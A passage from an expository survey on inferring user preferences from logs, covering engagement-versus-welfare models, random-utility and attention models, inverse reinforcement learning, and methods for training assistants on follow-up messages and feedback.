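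Evans and colleagues had earlier used assumptions of this kind to write a program that calculates how probable each combination of preferences and biases is, given a person's choices. The program allows for several explanations of the choices at once, including false beliefs, hyperbolic discounting and random error.

In one test, a person went out to eat three times, choosing a donut shop twice and a vegetarian cafe once. On the trip to the cafe, they took a longer route that avoided passing a donut shop. A program that allowed only for random error inferred that the person preferred donuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a 59 percent probability that they preferred the cafe, because someone who expects to be tempted has a reason to take the detour.

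The researchers then showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 percent thought the person preferred the cafe. With so few people, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so we can't tell whether most people would agree. Still, the result shows that people don't always assume that what someone chooses most often is what they like best.

An assistant's log might contain a similar detour if a user adds a standing instruction to be blunt, then keeps picking the more flattering answers. The instruction is some evidence that the user sees flattery as a temptation. But this inference works only if the developer included temptation among the possible explanations. A program that models only false beliefs and discounting will miss any other bias.

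### When more engagement means less welfare

Temptation is especially important for products whose developers try to increase use. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a platform that wants to make its users happy but can see only how long they stay. The paper compares the platform to a host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing a guest finish it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping someone would take them away.

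In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the reflective self's utility is what counts. The user looks at one item after another, such as posts or videos. Three numbers describe the content:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, while it is still interested.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, which then moves on to the next one without thinking.

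Let W be the value of the time an item takes, if the user spent it elsewhere. The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, the impulsive self adds another p/(1 − p), which cost time and have no value. So on average,

items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the reflective self stays away altogether. Here are some examples with W = 1:

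| Content | v | q | p | Items viewed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More tempting | 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Drawn out | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Much more tempting | 3 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the changes raise the average session from two items to five, but only one of them makes the user better off. The platform can't use session length to tell them apart. If it keeps making content more tempting, engagement will rise steadily until the user suddenly quits.

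Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for users, it must be either more tempting than the best content, or less valuable per item but able to hold users' interest for longer. Their example of the second kind is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The second kind seems the more likely problem for a coding assistant. A programmer who needs five messages to fix a bug instead of two will look more engaged, so a developer who rewards continued conversation could end up rewarding slow help.

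The researchers also prove that maximizing engagement gives nearly the best result for users if no content is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable. To check whether this holds, they suggest surveying a small share of users. If people say they are happier after longer sessions, engagement is probably a reasonable guide. A platform could also ask how long people had meant to stay. In the model, someone who wanted two items and viewed five has a p of 0.75.

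All this assumes that the reflective self's wishes are the person's real preferences, and Armstrong and Mindermann say we can't avoid making assumptions of this kind. The assumption is plausible for potato chips, but less obvious for someone who planned to work all evening and ended up enjoying a conversation.

### Comparing behavior with what users say they want

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested for such a gap on Twitter (now X). They recruited 806 people in the United States in February 2023 who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. At the time, the algorithm ranked tweets by predicting actions such as replying, retweeting or lingering. The researchers also collected the ten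 most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

The tweets Twitter's algorithm selected were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, and more partisan and more hostile to the other political side by 0.24 each. Reading them made people feel worse about the other side by 0.17 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with recent tweets, so their behavior seemed to favor it. But when asked, users didn't prefer the political tweets it selected.

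The comparison with recent tweets is useful because it holds constant whom people follow. If the algorithm's choices were angrier only because users liked to follow angry accounts, the recent tweets would have been just as angry. But the study doesn't prove that people's answers were closer to their real preferences than their clicks were. Someone might enjoy political insults and be embarrassed to admit it. The researchers also asked about each tweet only once, so we don't know how stable the answers were.

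Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the tweets each person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the algorithm's, but it may also have shown people more tweets that agreed with their politics. A developer who switched from clicks to surveys might face the same tradeoff.

A newer experiment compared three feeds over two months: one based on engagement, one chronological, and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly (Northwestern University, 2026). The researchers surveyed participants every week and found that the third feed reduced exposure to toxic content while people enjoyed the platform about as much. This suggests that much of the toxic content that drew people's attention added little to their enjoyment.

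## Econometric models of noisy and context-dependent choice

GARP makes no allowance for mistakes, so a user who knows exactly what they want can fail it because of one stray click. The Bradley–Terry model allows for mistakes but assumes that they follow one particular pattern. Econometricians have developed other models for choices that are noisy, that depend on what people happened to notice, or whose benefits come only later. These models can extract more information from a log than a consistency test can, but they require stronger assumptions about how people choose and work only if the log contains certain data.

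### Preference strength and noise

In a random utility model, a person's utility for each option is a fixed value plus a random disturbance:

U_i = v_i + ε_i

The person picks whichever option has the highest total. Suppose the disturbances are independent of one another and follow a Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail, with spread σ. The chance of choosing A is then

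P(A) = e^(v_A/σ) / (the sum of e^(v_j/σ) over every option j on the menu)

This is the logit formula, which machine-learning researchers call softmax. With two options it reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula, where the score r equals v/σ, the strength of a preference divided by the amount of noise.

No number of votes can separate the gap in value between two options from the spread of the noise. If 73 percent of choices favor A, the gap could be 1 with a spread of 1, or 5 with a spread of 5. Researchers usually deal with this by picking a unit. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) set the noise to 1 and measure everything else relative to it.

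That convention makes it hard to compare groups. Suppose experts choose a correct draft over a tidy one 88 percent of the time, and beginners do so 73 percent of the time. The fitted gaps are 2 and 1, so experts seem to care twice as much about correctness. But beginners may care just as much and be worse at telling which draft is correct. Likewise, if a user's choices are more lopsided in June than in January, their preference may have grown stronger, or they may have become better at judging drafts.

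Trade-offs are easier to recover, because the noise scale σ cancels out of a ratio. If fixing a bug raises a draft's score by 2 and cutting ten lines raises it by 0.5, then fixing a bug is worth cutting 40 lines, whatever σ is. A developer could check whether experts and beginners make the same trade-off. Estimating trade-offs requires a log that records every option the user was offered, along with its features, and the features must vary separately. If the correct drafts are always the long ones, nobody can work out how much brevity users would give up for correctness.

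The logit formula can measure the strength of a preference only because choices are noisy. If a user always made the same choice when given the same options, those choices would reveal only a ranking. Krishnamurthy points out that a ranking is also all that a revealed-preference test can recover.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes several explanations of the noise in people's choices that lead to the same formula. Economists usually attribute the noise to something the person knows and the analyst doesn't, such as that they need the code by noon. Some machine-learning researchers treat it as error. In a 2015 model by Matějka and McKay, inspecting the options takes effort, so people choose with incomplete information. The right response for a developer depends on the explanation, which choice frequencies alone don't reveal. A developer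 should include more context in the prompt if the person has a hidden need, ignore the noise if it is error, and make drafts easier to compare if inspecting them takes effort.

### Drafts that are nearly the same

Suppose users split evenly between a short draft, A, and a long one, B. The assistant then adds a third draft, B2, identical to B except for one variable name. All three drafts have equal scores, so the logit formula predicts that each will get a third of the choices. But people who wanted a short draft still want one, so the real split will be closer to 50 percent for A and 25 percent each for B and B2.

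The formula fails because it assumes independent disturbances. A user who wants more explanation today will find both B and B2 more appealing. Under logit, the ratio between A's share and B's share can't depend on which other options are available, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. They usually illustrate its failure with commuters who choose between a car and a red bus, and are then offered a blue bus that is otherwise identical.

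A developer can make the same mistake in reverse. Fitting a logit model to the 50, 25, 25 split gives A a utility ln 2 (about 0.69) higher than B's and predicts that A would win two thirds of its direct comparisons with B, when in fact they would tie. If an assistant tends to produce several long drafts and one short one, long drafts will look less popular than they are.

Similar drafts can also make choices more lopsided. Suppose B2 is B with a typo corrected. The disturbances the two drafts share cancel out, so nearly everyone who compares them will pick B2, even though each ties with A. This could help explain why, in the Arena votes that Bakshi and colleagues studied, closely related models beat each other more often than their scores predicted.

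Econometricians handle similar options with models in which those options share part of their noise. The best known is the nested logit, which sorts the options into groups. To fit one, a developer needs menus that mix similar and dissimilar drafts. If every menu in the log pairs two unrelated drafts, the ordinary logit may fit the log well but predict choices poorly when the assistant offers three drafts.

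### Testing a population without assuming a noise distribution

The 50, 25, 25 split contradicts logit but not random utility in general, because half of the users could rank A first, a quarter B and a quarter B2. Is there any pattern of choices that no mixture of stable rankings could produce?

McFadden and Richter answered this in 1991 with the Axiom of Revealed Stochastic Preference. Under the axiom, for any list of menus with one choice from each, the shares of people who make each choice can't add up to more than the largest number of those choices that a single ranking could produce.

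For three drafts, the list might be A over B, B over C, and C over A. A single ranking can produce at most two of these choices, so the three shares can't add up to more than 200 percent. The three users from the last section each had a consistent ranking, and their two-to-one majorities on each pair pass the test because they add up to exactly 200 percent. Majorities of 70 percent on each pair would add up to 210 percent, which no mixture of rankings could produce.

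Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, turned this axiom into a statistical test for purchases that requires no assumption about how tastes vary across the population. In the earlier shopping example, prices are (1, 2) on Monday and (2, 1) on Tuesday, with 10 to spend each day, so the budget lines cross at 10/3 units of each good. A shopper who buys less than 10/3 of the first good on Monday could have afforded that bundle on Tuesday with money to spare. Likewise, a shopper who buys less than 10/3 of the second good on Tuesday could have afforded that bundle on Monday with money to spare. A consistent shopper can't do both, so if everyone is consistent, the two shares can't add up to more than 100 percent. If 55 percent of Monday's shoppers do the first and 50 percent of Tuesday's do the second, at least 5 percent of the population must be inconsistent.

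With more budgets, the method cuts each budget line wherever another one crosses it. Two purchases on the same segment reveal the same preferences, so the analyst can treat them as one choice. A computer then lists every combination of segments that a consistent shopper could choose. Each combination is a type, and the computer checks whether some weighted mixture of types matches the observed share of choices on each segment. In Kitamura and Stoye's analysis of household spending, the longest list had 336,467 types.

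A big advantage of this approach for assistant logs is that no user has to choose from more than one menu. The average Arena user cast fewer than three votes, too few for a useful individual test, but thousands of users' votes together could still reveal a contradiction.

However, we can infer little about individuals from a pass. Suppose that half of the shoppers make each of two purchases that together violate GARP. Everyone is consistent if nobody makes both purchases, but half of all shoppers violate GARP if the same half makes both. The population passes in either case because the shares are identical.

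Kitamura and Stoye applied the test to British household spending from 1975 to 1999, in blocks of seven or eight years. In most blocks the observed shares didn't quite fit any mixture of consistent households, but the misfit was never statistically significant (the smallest p-value was 0.13). In one block, two shares added up to 1.006 when their total should have been less than 1. Kitamura and Stoye explain that when two budgets are nearly the same, the true total is only just below 1, so a little sampling noise will often push it over.

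The test needs large samples. In one simulated population that violated the theory, it detected the violation 33 percent of the time with 100 people per budget, and 98 percent of the time with 1,000. The test also requires that the people shown each menu come from the same population. If an assistant shows long drafts mainly to students and short ones mainly to engineers, differences between the two groups can look like inconsistency. A suitable log would therefore contain a few complete menus, each shown to a large and comparable sample of users. Freshly generated answers don't meet this condition until someone groups them, and grouping creates its own problems.

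### Errors in the record

So far we have assumed that the log records choices correctly. If it doesn't, a person who chooses consistently can fail a test of consistency because of errors in the log.

The earlier shopper violated GARP by buying (2, 4) on Monday and (4, 2) on Tuesday, but the record may be wrong. If they really bought (5, 2.5) on Monday and (2.5, 5) on Tuesday, which also cost 10 each, their choices satisfy GARP. An analyst who accepts any correction of this kind can explain away any violation. Aguiar and Kashaev (2018), in *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error*, therefore note that a revealed-preference test has no power without limits on the errors, but rejects too often if it ignores them.

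They solve this by assuming something about the average error across the population and leaving the rest of the error distribution open. For household surveys, they assume that people report their total spending correctly on average, even if they misremember what they spent it on. They cite a Danish study that compared survey answers with official records and found no significant difference in average total spending. For experiments, they assume that the errors in each quantity, or in each price, average to zero.

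The survey assumption permits the measurement errors that would excuse our shopper, because they leave total spending unchanged on both days. It would also permit the same errors for every shopper in the sample, so it can't make an ordinary GARP test informative. Under the stricter assumption, errors in the opposite direction elsewhere in the sample would have to balance these.

Aguiar and Kashaev used the survey assumption to test a stricter theory, in which people also discount the future at a constant rate and therefore stick to their plans. The standard test, which assumes error-free records, rejects this theory for Spanish households. Once they allowed for errors, they could no longer reject it for people living alone, but they still rejected it for couples. They suggest that couples look inconsistent because their spending combines two people's preferences. Logs from an assistant account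 shared by two colleagues could fail the test for the same reason.

Their other application used data from a well-known experiment, in which the standard test rejects utility maximization for most participants. The theory still failed badly when the researchers assumed that participants had slipped when entering their choices, but they could not reject it when they assumed that participants had misperceived the prices. The data and the theory were the same in both cases, so the difference in results came entirely from the kind of mistake the researchers allowed.

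Outside evidence can help settle this. To see how large slips are, Aguiar and Kashaev used data from an experiment by Kurtz-David and colleagues. Participants were asked to click on a marked target, so any miss was a clicking error rather than a preference. A developer could similarly ask a few users to copy a particular draft and count how often they copy the wrong one.

But many errors in assistant logs lean in one direction. The code-completion plugin that treats ten seconds of silence as a rejection will produce false rejections but has no comparable source of false acceptances, so the errors don't average out to zero. Before using Aguiar and Kashaev's method, a developer would need a sample of events for which they know both what the log recorded and what the user meant. Even then, the result applies to the group, and the method can't identify which households are consistent.

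### Options that nobody looked at

A log can record a menu perfectly and still be wrong about which options the user considered. Suppose 60 percent of users prefer draft B to draft A, but half of all users read only the first draft and take it. The readers and the non-readers have the same preferences. The table shows how much of the total vote A gets from each group:

| | A always first | B always first | Random order |
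|---|---|---|---|
| From the half who read only the first draft | 50% | 0% | 25% |
| From the half who read both | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A's total | 70% | 20% | 45% |

If A always comes first, it wins by a wide margin, although most users prefer B. Randomizing the order corrects the direction, and B now wins with 55 percent of the votes, but its Bradley–Terry lead is only 0.20 when it should be 0.41. More votes won't correct this, because the non-readers keep pulling the result towards a tie.

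A developer who records the order can recover the true preference exactly. A's share is 50 points higher when it comes first, so half of the users must be choosing whatever comes first. The other half contribute 20 points to A's share out of a possible 50, so 40 percent of them prefer A.

However, this correction depends on an assumption about who read both drafts. Suppose instead that everyone reads both, and that half see no difference and take the first, 30 percent want B and 20 percent want A. The log would look the same, but the estimate that 60 percent of users prefer B would be wrong, because half of them have no preference. Researchers can distinguish the two cases only if the log records whether users opened the second draft or scrolled down to it.

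The correction also assumes that readers and non-readers want the same things. Suppose half of users read the options and 55 percent of them prefer A, while 75 percent of the non-readers would prefer B if they looked at it. Then 60 percent of all users would prefer B. But with a random order, non-readers split evenly, so A gets 25 percent of the total vote from them and 27.5 percent from readers, and wins. Randomization shows which option is preferred by people who pay attention, and they may not be typical.

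Economists call the options a person noticed the consideration set, and have found several ways to learn about it from choices. Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume only that removing an option a person hadn't noticed doesn't change what else they notice. Suppose a user picks the short draft from a menu of short, long and bulleted drafts, but picks the long one when the bulleted draft is removed. By the ordinary rule, these choices contradict each other. In their model, the user must have noticed the bulleted draft, since removing it changed the choice, and so must prefer the short draft to it. The choices don't reveal how the user ranks short against long, because they may not have noticed the short draft on the smaller menu.

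In *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (2014), Manzini and Mariotti give each option its own fixed chance of being noticed. Suppose an assistant offers a user two drafts, A and B. The user prefers B but notices it only 40 percent of the time, and notices A 90 percent of the time. They then choose B 40 percent of the time, A 54 percent, and neither 6 percent, so A looks like the favorite. If the assistant drops A, B's share stays at 40 percent, but if it drops B, A's share rises to 90 percent. B was taking choices from A, but not the reverse, so B must be the preferred draft.

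Both methods need menus that differ by a single option. Masatlioglu and colleagues' method also needs the same person to choose from each menu. Manzini and Mariotti's needs enough repeated choices to estimate the shares, and a record of when the user chose nothing. Regenerating a response adds one draft to the menu, but the user has usually seen the old drafts already, so their attention has probably changed.

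Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, detect inattention by looking for asymmetric responses to changes in quality. If every user reads both drafts, A and B, making A slightly worse should move as many users to B as making B worse by the same amount moves to A. But if some users read B only when A contains an obvious error, an error in A will drive away more users than the same error in B, because many users never see B. In a laboratory experiment, the researchers recovered both preferences and attention from choices alone.

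But their method would detect nothing in our two-draft example, because the share of non-readers stays at half however good the drafts are, which makes the response symmetrical. The method works only if quality affects attention and the log contains a measure of quality that varies for reasons unrelated to who the user is.

### Evidence from search results

Search engines offer the best evidence on how much order matters. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, tracked students' eyes as they used Google and secretly swapped the top two results for some of them. Those students still tended to click the top result, even when independent judges had rated the one below it more relevant. Students who saw the first ten results in reverse order looked at more of them. This suggests that a bad first answer leads people to read further,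 which is the kind of response that Abaluck and Adams-Prassl's method relies on.

Ursu (2018), in *The Power of Rankings*, studied data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown hotels to some customers in random order. Customers clicked more on hotels near the top, but among the hotels they clicked, position had no effect on which one they booked. This supports treating position as something that affects whether people look at an option rather than how much they like it. The finding may apply less well to drafts, since people probably check a hotel more carefully before paying for it than they check a paragraph before copying it.

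Position bias is extreme when an assistant shows one answer at a time, because every user sees the first answer but only some see later ones. Chang and colleagues recorded participants' eye movements and found that they read the left and right answers differently even when the two appeared side by side. A log of comparisons must at least include the position of each answer, and the assistant must have randomized the order. If the better model always appears on the left, no later analysis can separate the effect of its quality from the effect of its position.

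### Choices that pay off later

All the models so far treat each choice in isolation. But people often do something unpleasant now because it helps later. A user who rephrases a request spends time typing in the hope of a better answer.

Economics and computer science have both developed models for this. Economists use dynamic discrete choice models to predict how people would respond to a new tax or price. In computer science, Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 as a way to learn a goal from demonstrations and then train a machine to pursue it. Rawat and Rust show that the two fields arrived at almost the same model.

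The model has states, such as "the answer is half right", and actions, such as rephrasing. Each action brings an immediate reward, r, and leads to a new state with some probability. A discount factor, β, between 0 and 1, says how much the person cares about later rewards. The total value of an action is

Q(state, action) = r(state, action) + β × the expected value of the next state

People then choose according to the softmax formula, with Q in place of v. The value of the next state depends on what the person is likely to do there, so the analyst has to solve for all the values together. The analyst estimates the rewards by searching for those that make the recorded actions most probable.

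Suppose a programmer has a half-right answer. Fixing it by hand is worth 2, measured in units of noise. Rephrasing costs 1 in time and effort. It produces a good answer, worth 5, with a probability of 80 percent, and otherwise the programmer fixes the code by hand after all. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of rephrasing is

−1 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2) = 2.96

This is 0.96 more than fixing the code straight away, so the programmer rephrases 72 percent of the time. The programmer dislikes rephrasing and does it to save time later, but a model that ignores the later effects of each choice would imply that they like it better than fixing code.

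The example also shows why rephrasing is a poor measure of dissatisfaction. If retries worked only 40 percent of the time, the programmer would rephrase 47 percent of the time. If the developer then raised the retries' success rate to 80 percent without changing the first answers, rephrasing would rise to 72 percent. Anyone who counted each rephrasing as a complaint about the first answer would conclude that the first answers had become much worse.

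These methods can work on a large scale. Rawat and Rust describe a system that learned travelers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Route choice suits the method unusually well because the map shows which other roads were available and where each leads.

### Many rewards fit the same behavior

The programmer's log contains only the 72 percent. At least three explanations fit it:

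| Explanation | Immediate reward of rephrasing | Believed chance that a retry works | Discount factor | Rephrases now | Rephrases if retries work half as often |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dislikes rephrasing but expects it to pay off | −1 | 80% | 0.9 | 72% | 47% |
| Hardly minds rephrasing but doubts the assistant | −0.19 | 50% | 0.9 | 72% | 57% |
| Enjoys rephrasing and never thinks ahead | 2.96 | Irrelevant | 0 | 72% | 72% |

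(The last column assumes that the programmer learns about the change and halves the believed chance.)

The explanations agree about everything in the log and disagree about what happens when the assistant changes.

The ambiguity remains even if the analyst knows the person's beliefs and discount factor. Imagine a bonus for entering some state, along with a charge of the same size for leaving it. If the analyst discounts the bonus correctly, it never changes which action is best, so the rewards with and without it produce the same behavior. In general, an analyst can choose any number h for each state and replace the reward with

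r(state, action) + β × the expected h of the next state − h of the current state

At the extreme, we can use the logarithm of each action's observed probability as its reward. This always fits perfectly, and it treats people as wanting to do whatever they do, exactly as often as they do it. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument concerned people who might be irrational, but here the rewards are ambiguous even though we assumed that people choose sensibly.

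Van der Laan and colleagues prove that this reward still gives the correct difference in value between two ways of behaving. If the softmax model is right and the discount factor is known, a developer could use it to estimate how much users would gain from always rephrasing once instead of never rephrasing. The bonuses and charges shift both totals equally, so they cancel. But the result holds only while the user's environment stays the same, and that environment is the assistant, which training is meant to change.

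### Assumptions that narrow the rewards

To get further, researchers have to add assumptions. A common one is that people's beliefs match reality, which economists call rational expectations. It would rule out the programmer who doubts the assistant, because retries work 80 percent of the time. The assumption is doubtful for new users, who haven't had time to learn how often retries work. Rawat and Rust point out that some recent methods never estimate beliefs explicitly but still assume those beliefs are correct.

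The analyst also has to estimate from the log how often retries work, which is difficult because people may rephrase mainly when they can see what went wrong. In that case, the 80 percent success rate applies to them and not to the users who gave up. Rawat notes that an analyst with a fixed log can't change how the logged actions came about. To interpret the success rate as the effect of rephrasing, the analyst needs a record of whatever influenced both the decision to rephrase and the result.

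The analyst can also fix the reward of one action in every state. With three actions in each of ten states, there are 30 unknown rewards, but the log supplies only 20 independent probabilities because the three in each state must add up to 100 percent. Fixing one reward in each state leaves 20 unknown rewards, which the analyst can determine from the log if they also know the discount factor and how the states change.

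Leaving is the natural action to assign a reward of zero. In a study of serialized fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, Lee, Sudhir and Wang set the reward of quitting a story to zero, which let them estimate what readers got from each episode. That is reasonable for someone who puts down a novel, but much less so for a programmer who closes the window with the bug still there. If leaving at that point is really worth −3, setting it to zero makes every other action in that state look 3 units better than it is. A programmer who is trying to avoid failure would then appear to be enjoying the conversation. The model would fit the log just as well, so the developer could not detect the error from the fit.

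Sometimes the analyst already knows a person's goal and can use their choices to learn about their beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players, who plainly want to win. The study used their choice of serves to infer what they believed about their chances. If a programmer's only goal is to make a failing test pass, their decisions to rephrase a request or give up could reveal how much they trust the assistant.

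Observing people in more than one environment also helps. Rawat and Rust report that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved that this identifies the rewards up to a constant if the environments differ enough in how actions lead to new states. In our example, a version of the assistant whose retries help less would show whether the programmer enjoys rephrasing, because a programmer who does would keep rephrasing at the same rate. The comparison requires similar users on both versions and enough time for them to notice the difference.

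All of these methods need a log that links the messages in each session in order and records what the user saw before each action, what else they could have done, and what happened next. The log must also show whether the user finished the job or gave up before leaving. Most logs stop when the window closes, so a developer would have to learn this from another source, such as whether the code later passed its tests.

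## How assistants are trained on follow-up messages, accepted edits and reading behavior

Developers who train on logs usually apply a rule that converts each logged event into a change to the model, rather than trying to estimate users' hidden rewards. The rule contains their assumptions about what users want.

| Method | Input | Training signal | Assumption about preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
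| Self-distillation | An answer and the user's next message | How the message changes the probability of each word in the answer | The message shows what the user wanted from the start |
| User-guided rewrites | An answer and the user's next message | A rewritten answer counts as better than the original | The user would prefer the rewrite |
| Persona-based rewards | A request and a summary of the user's past conversations | The best-scoring of 64 answers counts as better than the worst | Users still want what they wanted before |
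| Suggestion rewards (Cursor Tab) | Accepted and rejected suggestions | A fixed reward for each outcome | One trade-off between help and distraction suits everyone |
| Real-time training (Composer) | Users' reactions to edits | Rewards that update the model every few hours | Users keep the edits they want and complain about the rest |
| Reading behavior | Mouse and eye movements | A prediction of which answer the user prefers | People read more of the answers they like |

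### Learning from the user's next message

A chatbot can often fix an answer after a user complains about it, but may make the same mistake in the next conversation. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer as though it had already read the complaint.

Their method takes the conversation so far (x), the model's answer (y) and the user's next message (o). It gives the model x again, this time with o and an instruction to use this future message as guidance. The model doesn't write a new answer. Instead, the method calculates how probable each token of the old answer has become, where a token is a word or part of a word. The training signal for token i is

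A_i = log [ π(y_i | x, o, earlier tokens) / π(y_i | x, earlier tokens) ]

where π is the probability the model assigns.

In an example from the paper, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they asked for YES or NO only. If the comma had a probability of 0.5 before the complaint and 0.05 after it, its signal is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3, so training makes the comma less likely. If the probability of "YES" rises from 0.8 to 0.9, its signal is about +0.12, and training makes it slightly more likely. Training one model to match another's probabilities is called distillation, or self-distillation when both sets of probabilities come from the same model.

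Nobody has to label which messages contain feedback. In another example, the user asks for an email and then asks what 27 times 4 is. The signals are all close to zero because the second question is unrelated to how to write the email.

The researchers trained four small open models on about 14,000 conversations between real users and older OpenAI models. These came from WildFeedback, which contains the roughly 3 percent of WildChat conversations that show signs of feedback. They also trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, on 14,000 WildChat conversations picked at random. Its scores were:

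| Benchmark | Before training | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard (math and coding) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard (creative writing) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Training on the selected conversations raised every score. Training on the random ones, which are closer to an ordinary log, raised three scores and slightly lowered two. Some of these changes are tiny, such as the rise from 83.9 to 84.5 percent on IFEval, which is about three more correct answers out of about 540. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more on AlpacaEval, from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on math and coding.

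The gains don't come from imitating the logged answers. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to do that, its AlpacaEval score fell to 18.9.

In a separate test, Qwen3-4B learned from a simulated user who wanted concise, casual summaries for beginners. After 50 interactions, its summaries beat the original model's in over 85 percent of comparisons. When the researchers reversed the simulated user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style, so the method can follow a changing preference. But the researchers wrote the preferences into the simulated user's instructions, and the same model played the user and judged the summaries. Real users' messages may express preferences less clearly and consistently.

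### Does self-distillation maximize what the user wants?

Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that it does, under assumptions they describe as idealized. They first assume that users choose their messages roughly according to how much they gain from them, as in the softmax models of the last section. If r(x, y, o) is the value to the user of sending message o after answer y, then

P(o | x, y) is proportional to P(o | x) × e^(r(x, y, o))

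where P(o | x) is the chance of the message before we take the answer into account. They also assume that the model, once it has the message, updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

π(y | x, o) is proportional to π(y | x) × P(o | x, y)

It follows that the average signal for a whole answer is

r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

Here r(x, y) is the average value of the messages the user sends after that answer, and it stands for how much the user likes the answer. Z(x, y) is the average of e^(r(x, y, o)) over P(o | x).

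The paper treats log Z as a normalization term, but it depends on the answer, so it can cancel out the reward. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a good answer or a bad one, and the user replies with either thanks or a complaint, which are equally likely overall:

| | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value of sending thanks | 2 | −2 |
| Value of sending a complaint | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of thanks | 88% | 12% |
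| Average reward, r | 1.76 | −0.24 |
| log Z | 1.43 | −0.57 |
| Average training signal | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The user values the good answer 2 units more than the bad one, but both receive the same average signal, so training would not favor the good answer.

This happens because, under Bayes' rule, the message is evidence about which answer the user saw. A complaint suggests that the answer was bad, so a model that updated this way would make the bad answer more probable. In practice, the model is prompted to use the message as guidance, which usually makes the bad answer less probable. The proof assumes that models follow Bayes' rule, but the method probably works because real models don't, so the experiments are much better evidence for it than the proof.

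### Turning complaints into comparisons

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a 2025 paper from Meta by Jin, Xu and colleagues, describes reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), which uses follow-up messages to create pairs of answers.

GPT-4o first sorted the user messages in WildChat. About 27 percent were opening requests, 40 percent were new requests, 27 percent were second attempts with feedback, 5 percent were repeats with nothing new, and 1 percent were praise. For each second attempt with feedback, a model rewrote the earlier answer to take the feedback into account, and the rewrite was labeled as preferred to the original in the training data.

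The user saw neither of these two answers, because the researchers replaced ChatGPT's original answers with new ones from Llama 3.1 8B, the model they were training.

They train on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula without a separate reward model. DPO scores each answer by how much more likely the model is to produce it than when training began, and widens the gap between the preferred answer's score and the other one's.

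Many requests get no feedback. For these, a model summarizes the user's past conversations as a "persona", which might note that the user likes statistics. Llama then writes 64 answers, and a reward model given the persona picks the best and worst as a preference pair.

To test the results, the researchers held out the last five conversations of 100 users. OpenAI's o3 model judged how often each trained model's answers beat ChatGPT's original ones:

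| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites without feedback | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites with feedback | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Rewards without personas | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Rewards with personas | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Most of the improvement came from rewriting answers without user feedback, which raised the win rate by 13.8 points. Adding the feedback raised it another 5.7 points, but only half a point on AlpacaEval, which has no information about individual users.

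The feedback also needed heavy filtering. The researchers discarded low-quality data, including any rewrite that a reward model scored below the original. Without these filters, the gain on the held-out conversations was 2.5 points instead of 23.4. The reward model therefore strongly influenced which users' complaints were used in training.

Holding out later conversations didn't test whether preferences persist, because o3 judged personalization by summarizing the user's earlier conversations and deciding which answer fit the summary better. If the user's tastes had changed, an answer that suited the old ones would still have scored well. Jin and colleagues did notice that some users' needs changed over time, and that others wanted different things for different tasks, such as full steps in math but quick advice about daily life.

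### Are complaints too noisy to learn from?

Liu and colleagues trained models on feedback in two ways, with mixed results. The simpler method trains a model toward answers that drew praise and away from those that drew complaints. With WildChat data, this raised Mistral-7B's score on WildBench, a benchmark of long and detailed requests, from −19.0 to 11.7, but lowered Vicuna-7B's from 26.0 to 24.3. Praise is a risky reward, partly because of the jailbreaking users described earlier. In both of the study's datasets, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones.

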